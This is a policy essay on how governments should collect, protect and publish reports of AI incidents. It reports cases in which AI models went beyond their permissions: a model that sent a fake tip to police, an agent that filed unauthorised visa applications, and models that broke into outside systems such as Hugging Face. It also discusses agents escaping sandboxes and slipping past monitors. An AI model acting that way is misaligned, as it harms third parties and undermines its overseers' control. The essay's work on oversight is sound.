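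### The first notice and three intervals

*Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, encourages organisations to report what they know immediately and send updates later. Companies often wait instead, because their lawyers want to be certain before the company discloses anything.

How soon a company must report an incident depends partly on what starts the clock. SB 53 counts 15 days from discovery, so a company that has not yet concluded that an incident occurred can say the clock has not started. The FRONTIER Act counts 72 hours from when the company "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. That is harder to evade, although the bill does not say whose knowledge counts as the company's. Before the Hugging Face break-in, different OpenAI employees each knew some of the relevant facts. A statute could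 attribute to a company the knowledge of any employee or contractor responsible for running or monitoring its models.

The delay between an incident and its disclosure consists of several intervals with different causes. In the Philadelphia case, according to the police statement reported by The Pulse of NH, the model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7. Detection therefore took 72 days, and notifying the affected party took another 9. Anthropic contacted the White House's Super Intelligence Force on October 9, 11 days after detection, according to the statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

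The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have shortened it by six days at most, while better monitoring could have shortened it by more than two months.

TechRadar reports that 84 days passed between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's notice to Australia. That is close to the 81 days in Philadelphia, but the total doesn't separate the time OpenAI took to find the breach from the time it took to report it. If OpenAI had found the breach on day 80, its monitoring would be to blame, whereas if it had found it on day 10, it would have waited more than ten weeks to tell a foreign government while any stolen data might have been circulating. Reports also need separate fields for notice to government and notice to the affected party. Australia was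 the victim in this case, but an American collecting body would need its own notice, and it should have a contact in each foreign government so that it can pass on warnings.

Without an official record, published accounts of the visa case disagree about when it happened. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts both batches in 2026. Anthropic found the incidents in late September 2026, so the larger batch went unnoticed for either less than two months or more than a year. PJ Media also points out that Anthropic's report did not name the agency that received the practice form, so the usual account relies on a plausible but unconfirmed link between two separate statements. A proper incident report would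 have given the dates and named the agency.

The incident form in the FRONTIER Act requires the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not require companies to state when they detected the incident or whether they told the people affected, and the bill's incident provisions do not require companies to tell them. Officials could add both questions to the form by regulation, but a duty to tell the people affected belongs in the statute.

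In October, the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure and said it would not tolerate late reports. But its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, which cites Axios.

### Follow-up and sorting

A notice sent within three days will contain mistakes, so the rules have to require companies to update it. Under the EU Code, a developer updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer amend its report "as necessary" but sets no schedule.

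Incident reporting usually fails when a report omits something and nobody corrects it. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the federal road safety agency and out of the follow-up report due ten days after the crash. It later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

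Evidence can also disappear, because a company may rebuild an infected computer or overwrite a half-trained model before anyone asks for a copy. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the October guidance therefore advises developers to preserve the model's weights, intermediate versions, network logs and the actions that safeguards blocked. A follow-up report should list what the company kept and what it lost.

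The body has to decide which reports to read first. Reports of an agent still at large, or of a flaw that other developers probably share, can't wait for the weekly batch. Severity scores help, but the October guidance leaves standard scores to future work, and companies will tend to underrate the severity of their own incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials must review every report from a developer but may choose whether to review reports from the public. This discretion is understandable because the public will send many minor complaints, such as those about rude chatbots. But someone should at least skim every public report, since a few will come from victims of incidents that the developer has not noticed.

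### Finding the cause and warning others

In cause analysis, investigators try to find out why the event was possible and what would prevent it from happening again. This is harder with AI because a model may behave differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's report on the workshop, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. The October guidance suggests replaying the recorded steps to see whether stronger controls would have caught them. It also recommends that people check the key facts, and that any model used for cross-checking come from a different family than the one that misbehaved.

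Investigators often stop at the first human error. Anthropic mainly blamed faulty test software and operations for its models' break-ins, according to TechRadar. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. That explains how the models could reach real companies, but leaves open why nobody checked the connection, why no monitor raised an alarm, and whether a more cautious model would have realised its targets were real. Incident reports should require separate entries for the model, its instructions, its surroundings and its supervision, so that a company cannot fill in one and leave the others blank.

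Companies should also report what they changed after an incident. HuffPost Greece reports that after the October disclosures, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. If a later incident occurs despite a fix like this, the body will have evidence about how well the fix works.

The last step, sharing lessons with other organizations, is the one that prevents the next accident. The aviation industry learned its importance in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no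 system for warning TWA's pilots.

AI developers have a little more contact with one another. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal reports to a government from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and officials. Public disclosure can help too. On July 21, OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. Nine days later, Anthropic published the results of its own search and urged other laboratories to conduct one.

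The statutes do much less. The FRONTIER Act requires only a yearly report of anonymous, aggregated information to Congress and the president, starting in January 2028. United's warning would have been of little use to TWA if it had appeared only in an annual summary. A collecting body should have the power to send other developers a short technical notice that omits the reporting company's name, and it should have a deadline of a few days for doing so.

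### What pilots get in return for reporting

The crash led to a reporting scheme for pilots, which NASA took over from the Federal Aviation Administration in 1976 and still runs as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and close calls. It has received more than two million reports and now takes in about 100,000 a year. At least two analysts screen each report, normally within three working days, and NASA alerts the authorities if the report describes a hazard that needs attention.

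People report partly because doing so can protect them from penalties. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration may still find that a violation occurred, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the agency has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA removes names before adding a report to the database, but it passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

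An AI version could copy these limits. A developer that reported a breach of a safety rule within ten days of noticing it would escape a fine, unless the breach was deliberate or repeated. This would work less well for individuals. Engineers at AI companies hold no government licence and mostly fear their employer, so protection from a regulator's penalties would mean little to them (the section on checking reports covers whistleblowers).

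NASA also warns against using its data to measure how common a problem is. People choose what to report, and they report more after a news story or a reminder from their union. A hundred reports of a fault mean only that it happened at least a hundred times.

### Why counts need a denominator

In June 2021, the US road safety agency issued a Standing General Order that required companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The first data, released in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes in cars with driver assistance. Tesla accounted for 273 of them and Honda for 90. Later amendments to the order are covered in the section on revising what developers must report.

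The agency cautioned against using these figures to compare manufacturers, but many readers took them to mean that Tesla's system was about three times as dangerous as Honda's. The gap looks far worse after adjusting for the number of cars. At the time, about 830,000 Teslas on American roads had such a system, against roughly six million Hondas, which gives 33 reported crashes per 100,000 Teslas and 1.5 per 100,000 Hondas. But Teslas send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while Honda had to rely largely on customer complaints, so it probably missed many crashes. The number of cars also does not show how many miles people drove with the system switched on.

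A body that collects AI incident reports needs to know, for every count, how much the models did and how much of that activity the developer reviewed. Suppose Developer A reports 12 incidents in 6 million hours of agent activity and reviews every transcript, while Developer B reports 4 incidents in 1 million hours but reviews a random quarter of its transcripts. A's rate is 2 incidents per million hours. If both companies' reviewers are equally good at spotting incidents, B's 4 reports imply about 16 incidents in its million hours. B's rate is then about eight times A's, even though A reported three times as many incidents.

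Hours of agent activity are an imperfect measure, because an hour spent summarising documents carries less risk than an hour spent attacking test networks with internet access. The return should therefore break activity down by type of task and level of access. Anthropic's first three incidents in roughly 141,000 transcripts work out at about one in 47,000, but that rate is for serious break-ins in cybersecurity tests that might have involved the internet, and should not be applied to office work.

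The body also has to define what counts as one incident. The 20 visa applications could be counted as one incident, two batches or 20 unauthorised acts, and the attack on Hugging Face was one incident involving about 700 agents. The simplest solution is to count incidents by common cause and record the number of agents, acts and affected parties separately.

### Estimating what nobody reported

Even compulsory reporting systems miss many incidents. The US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical device problems, MAUDE, receives more than two million reports a year. In 1986, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes, found that fewer than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the agency, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress later required hospitals as well as manufacturers to report, but some manufacturers still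 report late. Everhart and colleagues (2025), in the BMJ, studied more than four million manufacturer reports from 2019 to 2022 and found that about 9 percent arrived more than six months after the company learned of the event, when the normal limit is 30 days.

The body could roughly estimate how many incidents go unreported by checking what share of the incidents in one source of reports also appears in a second, separate source. Biologists use the same technique to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a later catch is marked.

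Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year. Journalists, victims and outside researchers find 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The developers therefore reported 10 of the 25 that others found, or 40 percent. If they also reported 40 percent of all incidents, their 40 reports imply a total of 100:

N = (40 × 25) ÷ 10 = 100

The two lists together contain 55 different incidents (40 + 25 − 10), so about 45 appear on neither. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 96 incidents, with a 95 percent interval of about 60 to 132.

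The calculation assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other. This assumption often fails. If journalists learned of five of the shared incidents from the developers' own announcements, those five aren't evidence of what outsiders would have found on their own. Without them, the outside list has 20 incidents and the overlap is 5, which gives 160, so the original estimate was too low. The estimate can also be too high if developers didn't bother to report five incidents that were already in the newspapers. Had they reported them, their list would have had 45 incidents and the overlap would have been 15, which gives 75.

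A worse problem is that some incidents can never appear on the outside list. Victims and journalists can find a break-in at another company, but not an agent that escaped its limits and stayed on its developer's own servers. Officials should therefore use the method only for incidents that reached someone outside the developer. They also have to recognise when two reports describe the same event. A disagreement over the year, as in the visa case, could make one incident look like two, which would shrink the overlap and inflate the estimate.

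Existing tallies cannot support the calculation. A TechRadar article lists roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of these actions reached an outside party. Its author puts the true number at more than 80, but he built that tally partly from the companies' reports, so the two figures are not independent. He also sells security services, which is another reason to check his list.

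### Compulsory reports, confidential reports or both

A compulsory system gets reports from companies that would rather not report, and it collects the same facts from each. It is the only basis for comparing developers. Its weakness is that companies report only what the law asks for. Lawyers write the reports, and they leave out near misses that fall just outside the legal definition.

Voluntary reports can contain doubts and small warnings that developers would leave out of a legal filing. Anthropic's October disclosures support voluntary reporting, since SB 53 probably required none of them. But Anthropic chose when to look and when to publish, and other developers also set their own timing. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by one of its Gemini models in May, according to TechRadar.

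Aviation uses both. Airlines must notify accident investigators immediately of a crash or certain serious incidents, and anyone may tell NASA about the rest in confidence. AI could divide the work in the same way, with compulsory individual reports for incidents and a confidential channel for near misses, ideally run by an office that cannot fine anyone. Hoefer adds a problem that both kinds of report share: a candid account of what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. (The next section covers how far the law can protect it.)

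If reporting near misses were voluntary, the body could not tell whether they were becoming more common. But requiring a separate report on each one would produce more reports than it could read, because a developer may run thousands of agents at once, and every blocked attempt to reach a forbidden website might count as a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of a control incident. A better compromise is to require each developer to send quarterly counts of near misses in a few fixed categories, such as blocked attempts to reach the internet or to tamper with a monitor, along with the hours of agent activity and the share of it that the company reviewed. The body could then ask for full accounts of a small random sample. Publishing a ranking by raw count would penalize careful companies, because those that watch their agents closely would report more near misses than those that don't.

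## Protecting, sharing and publishing the data

A thorough report on an agent that escaped its sandbox would name the software flaw the agent used, list its steps and explain why no monitor stopped it. Another developer could use that report to fix the same flaw. But an attacker could use it to find systems that still have the flaw, a rival could learn how the company trains its agents, and a victim's lawyer could quote it in court. Foreign intelligence services would want most of it too. Without any legal protection for this material, companies will write as little as they can, but if the law protects all of it, nobody outside the collecting body can check that body's work.

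### Freedom-of-information requests

Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from a company or other outsider. The leading case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop had taken in food stamps. Lower courts had long let agencies withhold such information only with proof that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

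That would cover most of what a developer sends, if the body's form promises confidentiality. It would not cover facts the developer has already told the press. It may not cover scores from the body's own tests either, because the body would have produced them.

A statute can close these gaps by exempting records. SB 53 exempts incident reports and the summaries on internal use from California's public records law. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, exempts assessments by licensed outside organisations but has no matching clause for incident reports. Since 2009, the Freedom of Information Act has required any new secrecy law to cite its specific paragraph on statutory exemptions, but the bill cites only the section. Judges might honour the exemption anyway, but a newspaper seeking the records could challenge it on this ground.

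The data-centre bill discussed earlier has the opposite default. According to Broadband Breakfast, operators' environmental reports would be public except for confidential commercial information. Publishing by default suits electricity and water figures, which are of little use to an attacker.

### Lawsuits and enforcement

A court can still obtain a report that is withheld from journalists. American law bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report in a civil action for damages, so investigators can give a probable cause without deciding who is liable. The bar protects the Board's conclusions but not the underlying facts. The Board's regulations let courts admit investigators' factual reports, and injured passengers can still obtain maintenance records and question witnesses.

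Congress went further in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Plaintiffs cannot obtain a company's report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, and courts cannot admit them as evidence. Regulators may not base an enforcement action on information they got solely from the report. Plaintiffs can still obtain the company's ordinary logs and emails.

This is the better model for AI, because the most useful part of an incident report is often an engineer's frank guess about what went wrong. Without such a limit, a careful lawyer would remove that guess before the company filed the report. Victims can still use the evidence, though they lose a convenient summary of it.

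The statute needs a clause on legal privilege. Companies often have lawyers direct an internal investigation so that its findings stay privileged. Most federal appeals courts hold that a company that voluntarily gives privileged material to one agency can no longer claim privilege against anyone else. Congress made an exception that lets banks show such material to their supervisors without losing the privilege, and an AI statute could include a similar one.

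The FRONTIER Act has none of these protections for developers. It directs officials to receive incident reports confidentially, but any state attorney general may opt in to receive them and may then sue the developer for breaking the bill's reporting rules. The bill provides for secure transmission to the states but does not limit how they use the reports.

Another bill, from Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres, would create a board to investigate major cyber and AI incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. This protection is limited, because a plaintiff could still use the board's findings to argue for liability if a court admitted them.

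### Leaks and break-ins

Under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), passed in 2002, an official who wilfully leaks data collected under a pledge of confidentiality for statistical purposes faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The ordinary federal law against leaking trade secrets carries a maximum prison sentence of one year.

CIPSEA also restricts the agency itself to using the data for statistical purposes, which exclude regulatory or law-enforcement action against an identifiable company. Energy companies had reason to want this protection, because in 1991 the Justice Department advised that the Energy Information Administration had to share identifiable company data with other agencies, including antitrust investigators.

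The same promise would be dangerous for incident reports. If a developer reported an agent still at large, the body could not give the developer's name to the police without the developer's consent. CIPSEA therefore suits quarterly near-miss counts and hours of agent activity. Incident reports need a separate clause that sets similar prison terms for leaks but lets the body act in an emergency.

Criminal penalties will not deter a foreign spy. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body with early access to models from every frontier company would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. A spy who now has to break into several companies could break into one agency instead. Nguyen used to be the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency.

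In January 2024, hackers entered an online system that held a similar collection. The cybersecurity agency CISA used it to store chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weak points. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything but could not rule out that they had seen the files. The plants were still exposed to this risk even though the reporting programme had lapsed six months earlier.

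The safest approach is to avoid holding the most valuable material, so the body should never store model weights. It can test a model on the developer's own machines and read sensitive logs at the developer's office. The FRONTIER Act lets developers insist on similar arrangements for their yearly auditors. To catch a developer altering the logs later, the body can keep a digital fingerprint of each file, which would no longer match if anyone changed a character. It can store company names apart from the reports, and keep details of unfixed flaws on computers with no outside connection.

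The FRONTIER Act also limits access to staff with a specific need to know. That is sensible, but it can keep staff from noticing connections like those that OpenAI's staff missed before the Hugging Face break-in. A small, heavily vetted team should therefore be able to read every incident report, with an automatic record of who opened what.

The EU's AI Act requires authorities to delete confidential data once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for. This reduces the damage from a break-in, but a body that collects evaluation data needs old records to correct its data series when it discovers a faulty test. Its statute should therefore list maintaining the series as one of the purposes for which it collects data.

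### Who sees what

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose that the content of information should determine who sees it. Only governments would see how a company builds its models. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all see information about risks, harms and safeguards. An incident report shared with other developers would describe the hazardous behaviour but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, compute and data. They concede that the categories overlap, because a technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial asset.

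Nguyen and colleagues instead divide information by sensitivity into public ratings, findings confidential to the laboratory, and classified details of capabilities. A workable scheme needs both ideas. The table applies such a scheme to an invented incident in which an AI agent escapes through a flaw in a shared store of software packages.

| Tier | Who has access | What they would see of the incident |
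|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | One more escape in the published figures, and a short account after the repair |
| Developer warning | Security staff at other developers | The flawed software, its version and how to close the hole, without the reporting company's name |
| Vetted research | Approved researchers in a secure room | The agent's transcript, with passwords and customer data removed |
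| Confidential file | Body staff with a need to know | The full report, including the company's name and logs |
| Classified | Officials and company staff with security clearance | A working method of attack on systems that the government uses |

The US Census Bureau offers a good precedent for the vetted tier. It lets approved researchers analyse confidential business records in secure facilities after a background check. The researchers face the same penalties for leaks as the Bureau's employees, and officials check all results before they leave the facility. Checking AI transcripts would take longer than checking a table of averages, since a dangerous detail could be anywhere in the text.

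The body's rules should assign each field of a form to a tier in advance. A developer could ask for more secrecy by naming the field and the harm it expects, and an officer outside the team that handles its reports would decide within a fixed time. Anyone refused access could appeal to a panel within the body and then to a judge, who could read the disputed passage privately. Companies need the same right to appeal when the body decides to release their information. Since *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), they have been able to ask a federal court to review such a decision by an agency.

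Classification needs tighter limits, because few outsiders can contest it. Nguyen and colleagues want the rules in place before any finding is classified, since national-security designations expand when nobody has defined them. The statute could require a written reason and an expiry date for each classified finding, and a yearly public count of such findings.

### What developers may black out

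Developers publish some documents themselves and can redact them first. SB 53 allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, but SB 53 does not require it to send the state an unredacted copy.

The FRONTIER Act does require that copy, so officials can see what the public cannot. It also adds a broad reason for redaction, which is protecting a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Some of these need secrecy, since publishing the list of phrases that trigger a filter would help people evade it. But outsiders judge a company's safety largely by its safeguards, and a developer could use this clause to hide weak ones.

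If a redaction in an outside assessment looks too broad, the Under Secretary, the federal attorney general or a participating state attorney general can start a review, but a journalist or researcher cannot. The Under Secretary must finish the review within 30 days. The bill sets out no such review for redactions in developers' safety frameworks, release reports or yearly audits. Extending the review to those documents, and letting members of the public request it, would be a small change to the text.

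### Rivals, other agencies and allies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to exchange information on exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how these companies use the agreement, and saw no public evidence that xAI systematically shares incident data with other companies.

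Competition law is one reason for developers to be careful about what they share with each other. Rivals that exchange prices, output or future plans may be forming a cartel, and discussing how long to delay a risky model is close to exchanging future plans. Warning a competitor about a software flaw is much safer. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats should not raise concerns, and a 2015 law exempted such sharing from the antitrust laws. The Congressional Record's *SA 6561*, an amendment that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed to the annual defence bill, concerns collaboration on AI security risks. It uses the 2015 act's definition of "antitrust laws", which suggests that the sponsors want a similar exemption.

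Having a statutory body collect the data avoids much of the antitrust risk of developers sharing it directly with each other. A company that reports because the law requires it, and receives warnings from the body, has not made an agreement with a rival. The body would still have to keep release dates, prices and planned training runs out of its warnings.

Kolt and colleagues would share information only with developers that contribute it, so that nobody benefits without taking part. This makes sense for detailed case files, but withholding an urgent warning from a company that doesn't contribute could leave a flaw unrepaired and harm people who had no say in the company's decision.

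Information should also flow back to the companies. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank possible improvements in AI security. Trusted systems for sharing incidents and threats came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The paper also recommends that governments give laboratories classified intelligence about threats. Some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, though these companies would not obviously profit from a public reporting channel.

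When the body shares a report with another agency, that agency should be bound by the same limits on its use. Otherwise a regulator could obtain information through the body that it has no power to demand from the developer. Multiple filings would also make confidentiality harder to protect. If stricter state laws stay in force, as Representative Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act proposes, a developer might report the same incident to the federal, California and New York governments under three sets of secrecy rules, and a journalist would request the report from the government with the least restrictive rules.

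Foreign governments will want access too, since an American model can break into an Australian database. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allies on the body itself. The EU's AI Act more narrowly allows confidential exchanges with foreign regulators under agreements that guarantee adequate protection. This seems easier to start with. A government with its own AI company to promote should receive warnings quickly, but it doesn't need a competitor's training methods.

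### When a total identifies a company

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both provide for yearly reports of anonymous, aggregated information about incidents. Aggregation keeps companies anonymous when thousands of them report, but it works less well here because only a handful of companies build frontier models.

Suppose five developers report 50, 40, 3, 1 and 1 incidents, and the body publishes only the total, 95. The developer with 40 can subtract its own count:

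95 − 40 = 55

It now knows that the largest count is at most 55, which is only 10 percent above the true figure. If it has heard that the other three developers had low counts that year, it will guess that the largest count is close to 55.

Statistical agencies use the p-percent rule to catch such cases. Let T be the total, x₁ the largest count and x₂ the second largest. The second company's estimate is too high by whatever the remaining companies reported:

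R = T − x₁ − x₂

The agency withholds the total if R is less than p percent of x₁. Here R is 95 − 50 − 40 = 5. With p at 15, the cutoff is 7.5, so the agency withholds the total. With p at 10, the cutoff is 5, so the agency can publish it. Agencies usually keep p secret because a company could use it to narrow its estimate.

Testing the top two is enough if companies work alone, since no company could estimate a rival's count more closely, in percentage terms, than the second-largest could estimate the largest's. The developer with 50, for instance, can calculate that the second-largest has at most 45, which is 12.5 percent above the true count of 40. But if the developers with 40 and 3 shared their counts, they could calculate that the largest has at most 52.

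| Remedy | Effect in this example | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the total | The second company learns nothing from it | The public figure, and perhaps related figures from which readers could work it out |
| Combine two years | None, if both years look alike: R is 10 against a largest count of 100, still 10 percent | Timeliness |
| Combine two types of incident | If the three small reporters had 12 incidents of the other type and the large ones had none, R rises to 17, or 34 percent | Any view of the two types separately |
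| Publish a range, 51 to 100 | The second company can place the largest only at 60 or less, 20 percent too high | Changes within the range, such as a rise from 55 to 95 |
| Alter each count randomly by 10 to 20 percent | The published total could fall anywhere from 76 to 114 | The ability to see modest changes |
| Ask permission to publish | With p at 15, both large reporters would have to agree, because 5 is also less than 15 percent of 40 | The figure, whenever either refuses |

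None of these works very well with five companies. Random changes, for example, largely cancel out across thousands of firms, but not when two firms supply 90 of 95 incidents.

The simplest answer is to stop promising anonymity where readers could work out a developer's identity from the published figures. The statute could require the body to publish, for each named developer, the number of serious incidents that affected somebody outside the company. Victims usually know about these incidents already. The body would publish the hours of activity and the share reviewed beside each count. Near misses could stay in broad ranges, since developers have the most freedom to overlook them. Naming companies would still give them a reason to argue that an incident was not serious, so the definition of a serious incident would have to leave little room for dispute.

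### How much to publish

The public bears much of the risk from these systems and has a fair claim to know how they fail. Representative Erin Houchin, praising the FRONTIER Act in a press release from the Office of Rep. Trahan, called the Hugging Face break-in "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." The Act, however, would keep individual incident reports confidential.

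Outsiders also find mistakes. In 2013, a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, obtained the spreadsheet behind an influential economics paper on government debt and found that it left several countries out of an average. Other economists had tried and failed to reproduce the result from published data, and could not tell why. An agency's own staff could just as easily make such a mistake.

Secrecy can prevent outsiders from judging even a major decision. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the order is unpublished and that the government pointed to a way round the models' safeguards without disclosing a specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already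 known. Outsiders had no evidence with which to decide who was right.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for technical details, because an attacker, and possibly a future model, can learn from a published transcript how to repeat an escape. Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to disclose safety results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously, since a developer that doesn't look for a danger has nothing to disclose. Compulsory tests would reduce that problem, but they cannot make developers look for dangers beyond those the tests cover.

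These arguments do not justify hiding that an incident happened, when it happened, what kind of harm it caused or how long the company took to report it. The body could publish those facts as soon as the immediate danger had passed, and release more of the file later. The law similarly gives the Federal Reserve about two years before it must name a bank that took an emergency loan, because naming the bank during a crisis might cause a run. A two-year delay would also suit most AI incident files, because by then developers should have repaired the flaw and replaced the model. If a file still contained something dangerous, the body would have to explain in writing why the file needed to stay closed.

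## Revising what developers must report

The questions on the body's forms become less useful as they age. A form written in early 2025 would probably not have asked whether agents in separate sandboxes could all write to the same package store, or how much AI systems contributed to building their successors. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan's plans for the FRONTIER Act now include AI's contribution to building its successors. The body needs a routine for changing its questions that keeps answers comparable from year to year.

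### Statute, regulation, form or guidance

Drafters can put a requirement in the statute, in a regulation, on the reporting form or in technical guidance, and their choice largely determines how long a mistake in the requirement will last.

| Level | What belongs there | Who can change it | Usual time in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The duty to report, the body's purposes and powers, penalties, confidentiality, outer limits for thresholds | Congress | Years |
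| Regulation | Thresholds within those limits, deadlines, definitions of terms such as "loss of control" | The body, after public comment | One to four years |
| Reporting form | Test conditions, incident details, the choice of prescribed tests | The body, with the White House budget office's approval | Six to nine months |
| Technical guidance | File formats, how to count attempts, worked examples | The body's staff | Days or weeks |

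Congress is the slowest route for revising reporting requirements. The Great American AI Act, the 269-page June draft behind the FRONTIER Act, could have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its sponsors split it up. Saxena reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared one committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

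To make a regulation, an agency has to publish a draft, invite comments, respond to the important ones and give reasons for the final version. The Government Accountability Office examined 16 major federal rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, and the quickest about one. An agency can revise guidance much faster, but it cannot penalise a company for ignoring it.

Leaving nearly everything to the form and the guidance would avoid most of these delays. However, the Institute for Security and Technology objects that a body free to update its own standards is "continuously open to influence by the most technically capable party", which here would be a developer. Public comment exposes some of the lobbying and gives companies time to prepare. A reasonable division is to require full rulemaking for rules on who reports and what penalties they face, and to use the form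 to specify the details they give.

The FRONTIER Act, in the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, is less flexible than this about incident details. Adding a field for the date of detection to the report form would require a regulation, just as a new threshold would.

The bill is more flexible about testing methods. Private verifiers choose their own, but they must explain how those methods will keep up with the technology, and officials must revoke a verifier's licence if its methods become obsolete. Fathom, a group that supports independent verification of AI, praises the bill for not fixing a single testing method in law. This flexibility is an advantage, but if each verifier updates its methods on its own timetable, results will not be comparable over time, so the body would still have to keep a few tests the same for everyone.

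### How much can change between reviews

Suppose a measure of capability doubles every d months, and the body reviews its questions every T months. Between reviews, the measure grows by a factor of:

2^(T/d)

| Time between reviews | d = 3 months | d = 4 months | d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 16 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 256 | 64 | 11 |
| 3 years | 4,096 | 512 | 35 |

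Four months is a plausible recent doubling time for the time horizon, the measure that METR applied to GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR's estimates of the doubling time have ranged from about three months to about seven, depending on the years and tasks included. Single measurements are uncertain too. METR's lowest estimate for Sol had an interval of 5 to 40 hours, an eightfold range that equals a year of growth if the doubling time is four months.

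The formula should be applied with care, because a model that can complete tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous, and a test scored in percent cannot keep doubling. Still, even the growth in the slowest column would be a problem for a form with fixed answers. Suppose the highest box is "more than four hours" and the best model today can complete two-hour tasks. After a year's growth at d = 7, the best model would manage tasks of more than six hours, and the form would record the same answer for it as for a model that manages sixty. Asking for the number of hours avoids this without any need to revise the form.

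The review interval is only part of the delay, because a new question also takes time to reach the form. If that takes L months, the growth before the body gets an answer can be as much as:

2^((T + L)/d)

The FRONTIER Act requires officials to review its thresholds at least every two years, and a change cannot take effect until 180 days after they publish the final rule. If writing the rule takes a year, up to 42 months (24 + 12 + 6) could pass between one review and the date a change from the next review takes effect. In that time, a quantity that doubles every 7 months would grow by a factor of 64, or by about 1,450 if it doubles every 4 months.

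Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act framework would use a much longer interval, with AI companies renewing a federal charter every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). With d at 4, the formula gives a factor of about a billion over that period. That figure is not a forecast, but officials would still need a way to change a charter's reporting conditions before renewal.

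### The review clauses compared

| Law or bill | What officials review | How often | Who can make the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks | At least yearly | Under Secretary, by regulation |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Compute, revenue and spending thresholds | At least every two years | Under Secretary, by regulation, upwards only |
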